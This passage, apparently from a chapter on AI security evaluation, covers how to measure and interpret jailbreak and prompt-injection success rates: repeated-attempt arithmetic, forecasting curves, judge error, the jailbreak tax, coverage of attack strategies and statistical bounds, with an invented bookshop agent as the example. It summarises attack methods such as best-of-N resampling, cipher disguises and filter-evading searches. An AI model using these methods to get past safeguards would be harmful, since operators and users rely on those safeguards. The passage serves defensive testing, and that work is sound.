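The result of an adaptive test depends on who carries it out. Hofer and colleagues measured this by changing only the AI model that wrote the attacks. They asked it for a single injection that would work across many tasks against Qwen3-4B. The success rate was 10.7% with GPT-5 mini as the attacker and 45.2% with GPT-5, so a test using only GPT-5 mini would have made the target look about four times safer. Besides differing in skill, the attackers were also reluctant because of their safety training, and some wrote injections that warned the target not to trust the injected text.

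This weakness affects only results that show a low attack success rate. If a clumsy red team breaks a defence, the defence is still broken. A tester can partly support a low success rate by showing how often the same attackers succeed against an undefended system. *Trident* (2026) reports that an adaptive search succeeded in 80% of runs against an undefended agent and 6.3% against the same agent with the Trident defence. The attackers were clearly competent in general, but they may have been bad at beating Trident in particular, since their search did no better than the strongest fixed attack, which succeeded 6.7% of the time.

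Using several attackers also helps find more successful inputs. Pooling the results of three AI attackers gave Jain and colleagues 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, though this took three times as many contests.

Testers can also measure the attackers' skill and report it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran jailbreaks on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted a curve for each target:

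ln(ASR ÷ (1 − ASR)) = α + β × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

Here α and β are constants for that target. Attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, perhaps because of heavy safety training, so the curve is only a rough guide.

If the relationship holds, a red team whose skill stays the same will report lower success rates against each new generation of models. If the bookshop's owner hired the same testers every year, the agent might seem safer each time. But dishonest customers can use newer models to write their emails, so their success rate might not have fallen.

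## What an attack success rate measures

Two equally skilled red teams can report very different success rates for the same agent if one makes more attempts. Suppose both try to get the same 50 forbidden refunds from the bookshop. One team asks for each refund once, gets three, and reports an ASR of 6%. The other asks for each refund up to 100 times, gets 35, and reports 70%. Both rates are correct, and the difference between them doesn't show that the second team attacks better or that the agent got worse between the two tests.

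### From an idea to a number

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like a poll's estimate of vote share. They distinguish four levels that red-teaming reports often conflate.

| Level | What it is | The first team's test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The broad idea that people care about | The agent is hard to cheat |
| Defined quantity | A probability that the threat model makes exact | The chance that a dishonest customer gets a forbidden refund with one email |
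| Test procedure | The requests, attacks and judge that stand in for the real thing | 50 invented requests, each sent once, and a check of the payment log |
| Observed number | The result of running the procedure | 3 refunds out of 50, or 6% |

Errors can enter between any two levels. The defined quantity may capture the concept badly. For example, an agent that never pays a forbidden refund may still give out customers' addresses. The procedure may also measure the quantity badly, for instance if no real customer would write emails like the invented ones. Finally, the result of a single run depends partly on chance. With three successes in 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. A larger sample narrows that range but doesn't reduce the other two errors.

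Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison between two rates is sound if the two defined quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each observed number is a good estimate of its quantity (measurement validity). In medicine, they point out, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. They found that red-teaming papers make this kind of comparison quite often.

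### One try against 392

Their main example is a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one, GCG, on a Llama 2 model. The new method left the harmful request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, while GCG got one. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

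A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The 89% and the 31% therefore estimate different things, and the gap between them can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using the different versions of the attack it produces as it runs.

They then tested how much of the new method's success came from repetition. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings became more random. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough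 for at least one success in 49 tries.

Simple repetition also compared well with more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, but tried the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent those plain requests 50 times each to one of the Llama 2 models, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and the model is several generations old. Even so, a new jailbreak should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

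### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If request i works with probability pᵢ on each try, and the tries are independent, then the success rate after N tries is:

ASR after N tries = the average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The one-try rate is the average of the pᵢ. It doesn't determine the rate after many tries, because that depends on how the chances are spread across the requests. Here are three agents with the same one-try rate:

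| How the requests differ | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| Half have a 10% chance and half never work | 5% | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| One in 20 always works and the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Persistent attackers would get nearly everything from the first agent, but persistence wouldn't help them against the third. Real systems seem to fall in between. In the Chinese test of open-weight models mentioned earlier, the 15% success rate per run would have risen to 56% over five runs if every request had had the same chance of success, but it rose to only 28.8%.

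Repeating attacks can also reverse their ranking. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One was a model trained to write jailbreaks, and the other made random changes to the letters of the request. The trained attacker did better on the first try, so an operator who tested each attack once would have judged it the greater threat. But the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

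The formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An attacker who learns from failures should do better than it predicts, and one who loses an account after 20 suspicious emails will do worse.

### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a smaller test. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, resent each of 159 harmful requests with small random changes until the model complied or the tries ran out. With up to 10,000 tries, this succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet had complied with only 0.6% of the plain requests on a single try. The success rate rose along a fairly regular curve:

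−ln(ASR after N tries) = a × N⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fitted for each model, using the first 1,000 tries. They then extended the curve to 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed the final ASR by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the models with the highest final rates. All the models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the rates.

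A success in such a test may also be less alarming than it sounds. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version of a request again, it worked only about 20% of the time. That doesn't matter to an attacker who needs one answer, but most of these versions would be too unreliable for someone who wants a dependable jailbreak to sell.

Feng and colleagues proposed a reason for the regular curve. They assume that the chances pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If so, the share of requests that still resist falls as a power of the number of tries. A tester who has made n tries per request can then predict the result of N tries:

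ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

The constant α depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero on each try, and the tester estimates it from the first n tries. Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in tries then halves the share that has not yet succeeded, so the forecast is 80% after 1,000 tries and 90% after 10,000.

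Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its predictions are too low mainly because it treats a request that failed 100 times as if it could never succeed, when a request with a one in 1,000 chance of success per try will usually fail 100 times as well.

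Two later papers question how general these curves are. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the beta method to another attack and found that it didn't fit. Some requests worked on almost every try, while a large share never worked in 100. The researchers had to model a separate group of requests with no chance of success. The original curves imply that every request eventually succeeds, whereas adding this group caps the long-run success rate below 100%, and 100 tries are too few to show which forecast is right.

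*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to a faster, exponential approach to 100% when the number of tries is very large. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this change to the small number of requests in the tests. That explanation is plausible, because any finite list has a hardest request. Once the others have succeeded, the remaining failures shrink at that request's constant rate, which produces an exponential curve regardless of the wider population of requests. For now, forecasting the success rate at about ten times as many tries as the tester has made seems reasonable if the curve fits the existing data well. Forecasts for a million tries depend mostly on which curve the tester chooses.

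### Forecasting rare failures in a large deployment

An operator may worry less about one persistent attacker than about the number of people who use the system. A test of 1,000 different queries can miss a failure that will almost certainly occur among a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures.

They start from the probability that a query produces the forbidden behavior, which can be above zero even for a query that has failed every time so far. They then look at how the most effective query improves as the number of different queries n grows. For large n, they expect roughly this relationship:

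−ln(success probability of the best of n queries) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The constants C and k are estimated from the ten most effective queries in the test. Suppose the best of 100 queries works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. The left side then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 should work about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2%.

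Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested the method on Claude models of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 was to succeed, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but even in those cases, a forecast of 1% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

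Many tiny chances can also add up, even when no single query would look dangerous in a test. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the forbidden output, the probability that at least one does so is 63%.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The second is serious for security because real attackers do adapt. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence instead of judging whole answers, because this takes much less compute. The method is therefore better at forecasting accidental failures and unsophisticated misuse than determined attacks.

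### When the requests or the judge are wrong

Even a well-defined quantity can be hard to measure. Errors can arise when some requests on a list of "harmful" ones aren't harmful, as with the political prompts by Chu and colleagues described earlier. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in the adult-content category, where one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

The judge is another source. Judges make two kinds of error. A false positive counts a harmless reply as a successful attack, and a false negative misses a real success. For a test with one try per request:

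reported ASR = (1 − false-negative rate) × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

A tester who knows both error rates can turn this around:

true ASR = (reported ASR − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the bookshop's owner tests whether the agent will write forbidden text, and the judge's labels give an ASR of 20%. Staff check a sample of replies by hand and find that the judge misses 10% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies. The true rate is then (20 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10 − 10), or 12.5%. If the judge actually flagged 15% of harmless replies, the true rate would be 6.7%. The correction therefore depends on how accurately the sample measures the judge's errors, especially when real successes are rare.

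A judge can also distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attacks succeed against exactly half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge misses 24% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies on the first system, but misses 10% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. Testers therefore need to measure the two error rates separately for each system, and for each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of text.

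In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) found that a faulty judge had distorted a comparison in their own data. The judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, gave an ASR of 16.8% for Llama 3 and 40.8% for Llama 3.1, which suggested that the newer model was much weaker. A second judge, an AI model that read the content, gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The first judge recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 replies were refusals with curly ones. This accounts for about 20 points of the 24-point gap, which is enough to discredit the original comparison. The second judge's figures may also be wrong, because Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet checked that judge against human labels.

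Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If an agent gives 100 harmless replies to the same request, there is a 63% chance that the judge will flag at least one, so an agent that never did anything wrong would appear to have an ASR of 63% after 100 tries.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, collected 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then ran four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and these did only slightly better than guessing. A majority vote wouldn't have solved the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. In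 one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

These results are probably worse than a typical judge's overall record, because the collection included only replies that one judge had already labeled harmful, rightly or wrongly. It therefore left out easy cases, such as flat refusals, and can't be used to measure how many real successes judges miss. But the replies that look harmful to a judge are the ones that determine an ASR, so the finding matters more than the unusual sample might suggest.

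The rates that Hughes and colleagues reported stand despite this problem, because they checked every flagged reply by hand. It matters more for the forecasts by Feng and colleagues, who relied on automatic judges. After 1,000 tries of the same attack on the same model, one of their judges gave an ASR of 98% and the other gave 88%. The forecasts' small average error shows that they can predict what a judge will flag, but it doesn't show how often the model would really have helped an attacker.

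### Whether the answer is any use

A judge can be right that a model complied even when the answer is useless. Niloy and Rahaman's content judge rated 29.1% of replies "harmful" or "partial", but only 2.6% "harmful", the category for usable harmful content. Counting partial answers can therefore change an ASR by a factor of eleven.

Checking whether instructions for a weapon would work is difficult and dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and graded the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded school arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drugs. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be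 about unicorns and magic potions, to test whether strange wording alone made the model worse at arithmetic.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The second accuracy is measured only on replies in which the jailbreak got past the refusal. With one popular method, in which another AI keeps rewriting the request, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Other methods, such as showing the model many examples of compliance, reduced its accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

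Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much accuracy it preserved, so ranking jailbreaks by ASR can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. A jailbreak with an ASR of 90% and a tax of 90% gets correct answers to about 8% of the attacker's questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). A jailbreak with an ASR of 30% and no tax gets correct answers to 27%.

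Evidence from newer models indicates that a strong jailbreak can leave the quality of a model's answers mostly intact. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of biology questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason for as long as possible. The most effective attack, an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, made Opus 4.6 lose only 2% of its accuracy. It also got 92% to 100% of harmful test questions past the filters on the three models that had them.

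This contradicts Nikolić and colleagues, who had found that the tax was about the same for larger and smaller Llama models. The difference probably comes from both the models and the attacks. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher, and Opus models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Being better at decoding helps less when another AI has rewritten the question and perhaps lost some of its meaning. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best score, as a serious attacker would.

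The tax has not disappeared everywhere, and it remained higher for questions that needed several steps of reasoning than for questions of fact. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters, so a low tax alone doesn't make them dangerous. The study covers one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. That seems right, because the attack that best evaded the filters was also among those that damaged the answers least.

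### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret an ASR only if the testers report how they produced it. The table lists the main details to report, with entries the bookshop's second red team might have written.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer with one email account who wants refunds that the policy forbids |
| Requests and their source | 50 requests based on last year's fraud, all clearly against the policy |
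| Choice of attack | A different email for each refund, developed on 30 other requests |
| Tries and counting rule | Up to 100 separate conversations per refund, and a win if any of them leads to payment |
| System tested | The live agent on 1 December, with its usual settings and filters |
| Judge and its errors | The payment log, with all 35 payments checked by hand |
| Value to the attacker | Full payment in every case |
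| Result and uncertainty | 35 of 50, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 82% |

The third row matters because papers use "top-1" both for rates that allow a new jailbreak for each request and for rates that require a single jailbreak for all of them. Testing an attack on the same requests used to develop it also inflates the rate.

The testers should keep the outcome of every try on every request, and publish it if possible. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to correct the published comparisons. With a full log, the bookshop's owner could calculate the second team's success rate on first tries alone and compare it with the first team's 6%.

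## How much of the threat model a test has covered

Coverage is how much of the attack set, and of the attackers' goals, a test has examined. The bookshop's two red teams reported different success rates, but both tested the same small part of the threat model, emailing the shop to ask for forbidden refunds. Neither tried to get a customer's address out of the agent or to plant instructions on a parcel-tracking page, so even if the success rate had been 0%, the owner would have learned nothing about those attacks.

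### Five kinds of coverage

| Kind | What it counts | A gap in the bookshop's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The things attackers want that the test tried to get | Customers' details |
| Attack mechanisms | The ways of getting the model to comply | Requests written in code |
| Access levels | The parts of the system the testers could touch | Web pages that the agent opens |
| Languages and media | The forms the attack took | Emails in Spanish, photographs of receipts |
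| Deployment configurations | The versions of the system that the testers attacked | A phone app with different tools |

A test can include every item in the threat model and still leave most combinations of those items untested. Suppose the owner lists 4 goals, 17 mechanisms, 3 kinds of access, 5 languages and 2 configurations. Seventeen well-chosen attacks can include every item at least once, but they cover only 0.8% of the 4 × 17 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,040 possible combinations. The test would probably miss a weakness that appears only when someone hides a request for addresses in a Spanish web page.

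Coverage also depends on whose list of attack types the tester uses. Xu, Hu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven types, while the MLCommons benchmark described below uses 17 mechanisms. Seven attacks could cover all of the first list but at most 41% of the second, so a tester can report higher coverage by choosing broader categories.

Testing can increase without covering more of the threat model, because people return to the methods they know. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a red-teaming contest in which 51% of the attacking conversations used impersonation or fictional scenarios, although another family of attacks had the highest success rate. Xu, Hu and colleagues also found that most jailbreak methods published since 2023 belong to three of their seven types, so a test that draws on the literature will tend to neglect the other four.

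### What the MLCommons benchmark covers

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports its coverage unusually clearly. Its taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks has four families, divided into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the testers ran 12 attacks, with at least one from each category. They then dropped one attack because of a problem with the judge, so one category has no result.

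| Kind | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 11 kinds of harmful content, with 24 requests for each | Specialised advice, extraction of system prompts |
| Mechanisms | 11 attacks from seven categories | At least six of the 17 mechanisms |
| Access | One message to a model whose workings the attacker can't see | Longer conversations, training data, weights |
| Languages and media | Text, with no separate results by language | Images |
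| Configurations | Eight open-weight models | Closed commercial systems, agents with tools |

The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

The plain requests drew unsafe replies 11.08% of the time and the attacks 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For version 0.5, MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported average gaps of 19.81 points across 39 text models and 25.27 points across five systems that also accept images. The smaller gap in the later version doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

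The gap also differed between smaller and larger models. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which, given the overall average, implies that it was close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. The benchmark's developers suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the disguised requests, that the judge may have failed to interpret the replies, or that the models may have detected the style of a jailbreak and refused it. A model that detects only familiar styles would still be vulnerable to unfamiliar ones, so a small gap on known attacks may be weak evidence of robustness to the rest of the attack set.

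The choice of mechanisms affected the result considerably. The rate of unsafe replies was 35.7% for role-play and templates, 32.8% for requests wrapped in a structured format, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for four other categories, including encoded text. A benchmark limited to those four categories would have shown a gap of less than four points.

The judge is a bigger problem. On a sample of replies labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe replies that often in the main test, every model's reported rate would have been at least 37.9%, even if the model never gave an unsafe reply. Its error rates in the main test must therefore have been very different, so the published ones can't be used to correct the results.

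### What zero successes prove

Suppose an attack drawn at random from some population succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If none of n random attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026) applies the rule to red teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. In Kaur's example, all 520 prompts got harmless replies, which puts the bound at 0.57%, or about one in 174.

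Small tests can rule out common failures but not rare ones. It takes 299 tests with no successful attack to rule out an attack success rate of 1%, and 299,572 to rule out one of 0.001%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

The bound is less reassuring when the population is large. Suppose a program can generate 100 million variants of known jailbreaks, and a tester tries 1,000 at random, and all of them fail. The upper bound is 0.3%, which still allows for about 300,000 working variants. If only one variant worked, the tester would have to try 95 million different ones to have a 95% chance of finding it.

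Even this calculation assumes that the 1,000 results are independent. If the variants come from 40 templates, with 25 from each, those that share a template will tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 294 independent tests. The bound rises to roughly 1%, or a million working variants. Kaur describes putting 294 into the formula as an approximation, but the correction certainly raises the bound.

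Adaptive attacks should be counted by campaign rather than by attempt. An expert who sends the bookshop's agent 100 emails, adjusting each one after the last, has carried out one trial. If 20 separate experts each ran such a campaign and all failed, the owner would have 20 trials, not 2,000, and the bound would be about 14% on the chance that another expert like them would succeed.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the red team is good at telling weak systems from strong ones. Let q₁ be the team's chance of breaking an insecure system and q₀ its chance of breaking an acceptably secure one. After a failure:

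new odds that the system is insecure = old odds × (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, one failed attempt by the team cuts the odds to a ninth. A tester using random prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much. But if the team also breaks 85% of secure systems, one failed attempt cuts the odds by only a third. The owner could estimate q₁ by having the team attack a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. Kaur reports that AI companies often build such comparison models but almost never publish how often their testers break them.

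These bounds apply only to attackers who choose attacks the same way the tester does. If 300,000 of the 100 million variants work, a random draw succeeds 0.3% of the time, but a customer who copies a working one from a forum may succeed every time. Testers also can't easily check whether their prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were very different from the queries. But most users aren't attackers, so a comparison with real attacks would be more useful, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

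### Holding some attacks out of training

Testers can learn something about how a system handles unfamiliar attacks by withholding a few from its developer. Kang, Sun and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019; a later version lists Kaufmann as first author). They trained 48 models to resist particular attacks, then introduced a test with six held-out attacks, including artificial fog, snow and warping.

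Their Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) score compares a model with models trained against the attack in question. For attack A at six strengths:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies of models trained against A)

A UAR score of 50 means that the model has half the accuracy it would have had if it had been prepared specifically for the attack. mUAR is the mean UAR over the six held-out attacks. The competitiveness ratio of Dai and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same idea.

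The next table shows models trained against small changes to every pixel. The rows differ in the maximum change allowed during training, measured in brightness steps out of 255.

| Maximum change in training | Score on the attack used in training | Mean score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 steps | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 steps | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 steps | 89.1 | 37.5 |
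| 32 steps | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training improved resistance to attacks not used in training, but only up to a point. Increasing the steps from 4 to 16 made the models better at resisting the training attack and worse at resisting the others. A tester who measured only the training attack would have picked the 16-step model and missed the loss. Training against a different kind of pixel change raised the mean score on held-out attacks to 50.7. Training against both kinds took twice the computation and raised the mean only to 50.9, while models trained against a specific attack scored above 80 on it.

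Later work has improved these results without closing the gap. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes a training method that helps against unforeseen attacks but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also notes that researchers have little idea which other attacks a given defence will resist. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) says that defences meant for unforeseen attacks still don't achieve high robustness across attacks, and instead studies how to update a model as new attacks appear.

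The bookshop's owner could use the method by asking the developer to train a filter on pleading and flattery, then test it on legal threats. Holding out a whole type of attack matters because a reworded plea would test little more than whether the filter had memorized its training examples. But somebody has still thought of the held-out attacks, and they stop being unforeseen once a developer trains on them.

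### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they missed in a rainforest survey. If they saw many species only once, they probably missed many others. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. It treats each input as an animal and each kind of program behavior as a species.

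The basic estimate, known as Good–Turing, is:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ s ÷ n

Here n is the number of observations and s is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose the second red team's 35 successful attacks used nine methods, four of which worked only once. The estimated chance that the next success would use a new method is 4 ÷ 35, or about 11%.

A related method, capture–recapture, estimates the total number of types from the overlap between two searches. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ methods, with m in common:

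estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

If one team finds 20 methods and another finds 15, with 9 in common, the estimated total is about 33. The teams have found 26 between them, so about seven are missing.

These methods have worked fairly well on software. Böhme ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose its next inputs. The reliability of such estimates isn't settled, since *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed to test it.

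Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, argue that developers can use s/n to estimate how likely a user is to meet an undiscovered bug. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of samples. An operator who needs a dependable limit should add a margin for error.

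Whether the assumptions hold for attacks on AI systems depends on who does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's results describe what the fuzzer is likely to find, and users' reports describe what users are likely to encounter. By the same reasoning, a red team's results describe what that team would find next. They describe what real attackers would find only if the team chooses attacks the way those attackers do, and attackers change their choices once something works.

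The teams in a capture–recapture estimate also have to search independently. If both read the same forum, they might have 13 methods in common instead of 9. The estimated total would then fall from 33 to 23, only one more than the 22 they would have found between them, although the agent would be no safer. Some methods are also easier for every team to find, which lowers the estimate too. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that such differences make the classical estimates too low, and that every estimate of this kind needs an assumption the data can't test.

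The count also depends on what testers treat as a distinct method. A jailbreak with a retired detective and one with a gossiping neighbour could be two methods or one. Finer distinctions produce more methods that appear only once, which raises s/n. The number of possible methods can also grow after the test, because connecting a new tool to the agent can create attacks that were impossible before.

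These estimates are therefore most useful as a warning that a team stopped testing too early. If a third of the team's successes used methods seen only once, it almost certainly did. If none did, the team may have found every method that works, or it may have run out of ideas.

### Can any list cover an open-ended attack set?

A more basic objection to measuring coverage at all is that any list of attacks people could ever run would include practically none of the texts a language model could receive. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *PIAtlas*, a survey of prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different texts of only 50 tokens.

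Damianakis and Psounis reply that working attacks aren't random strings. People build them using a small number of strategies, so a tester can try to cover the strategies. They propose six, according to what the attacker manipulates:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily an inspector can read it
- the reason to comply
- the situation or role
- the form of the answer

They derived the six strategies from the decisions a model makes before it acts on an instruction, not from a list of past attacks, hoping that new attacks would fit too. An attacker can combine strategies, but six allow only 63 combinations. Crossing those with the bookshop's four goals and three kinds of access gives 756 cells, few enough that an automated red team could work through them. FAR.AI also builds attacks by combining parts.

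The scheme has already exposed gaps in existing tests. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labelled several thousand. They found that widely used agent benchmarks test only some of the strategies. In a public contest where attackers could adapt, they favoured strategies that the benchmarks neglected, which is good evidence that the gaps matter.

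It is weaker evidence that the six strategies are complete. Damianakis and Psounis treat completeness as a hypothesis that a new attack could disprove, but the categories are broad enough that most new attacks could probably be made to fit one. This breadth also means that testing one technique doesn't show how a model handles the rest of the category. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct requests, but one technique defeated it. A tester who tried a different technique from the same category might have missed the failure and marked the category as covered.

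Some safeguards, such as the daily refund limit and the certificates for image classifiers described earlier, avoid the objection because they don't depend on recognising attacks. Each protects against only part of the threat model, so the owner still needs to test the rest.

The objection holds against any claim to have covered the whole attack set, but it is much weaker against a claim to have covered named parts of it. MLCommons argues that a benchmark meant to support purchasing, release or regulation has to explain why it includes or excludes each attack and hazard, and state what remains uncovered. The bookshop's owner could do this with the earlier table of 24 combinations by writing in each tested cell how many independent attempts the testers made and how many succeeded, and leaving the untested cells empty.

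## The effort needed to break a system

Suppose two cells in the owner's table each record one forbidden refund. The tester got one refund by sending a second email, but needed three weeks to get the other. Any annoyed customer could exploit the first weakness, but few would have the patience to exploit the other. The cost to break measures this difference as the money, time or computation an attacker is expected to spend before succeeding.

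If every attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, then:

expected cost = c ÷ p

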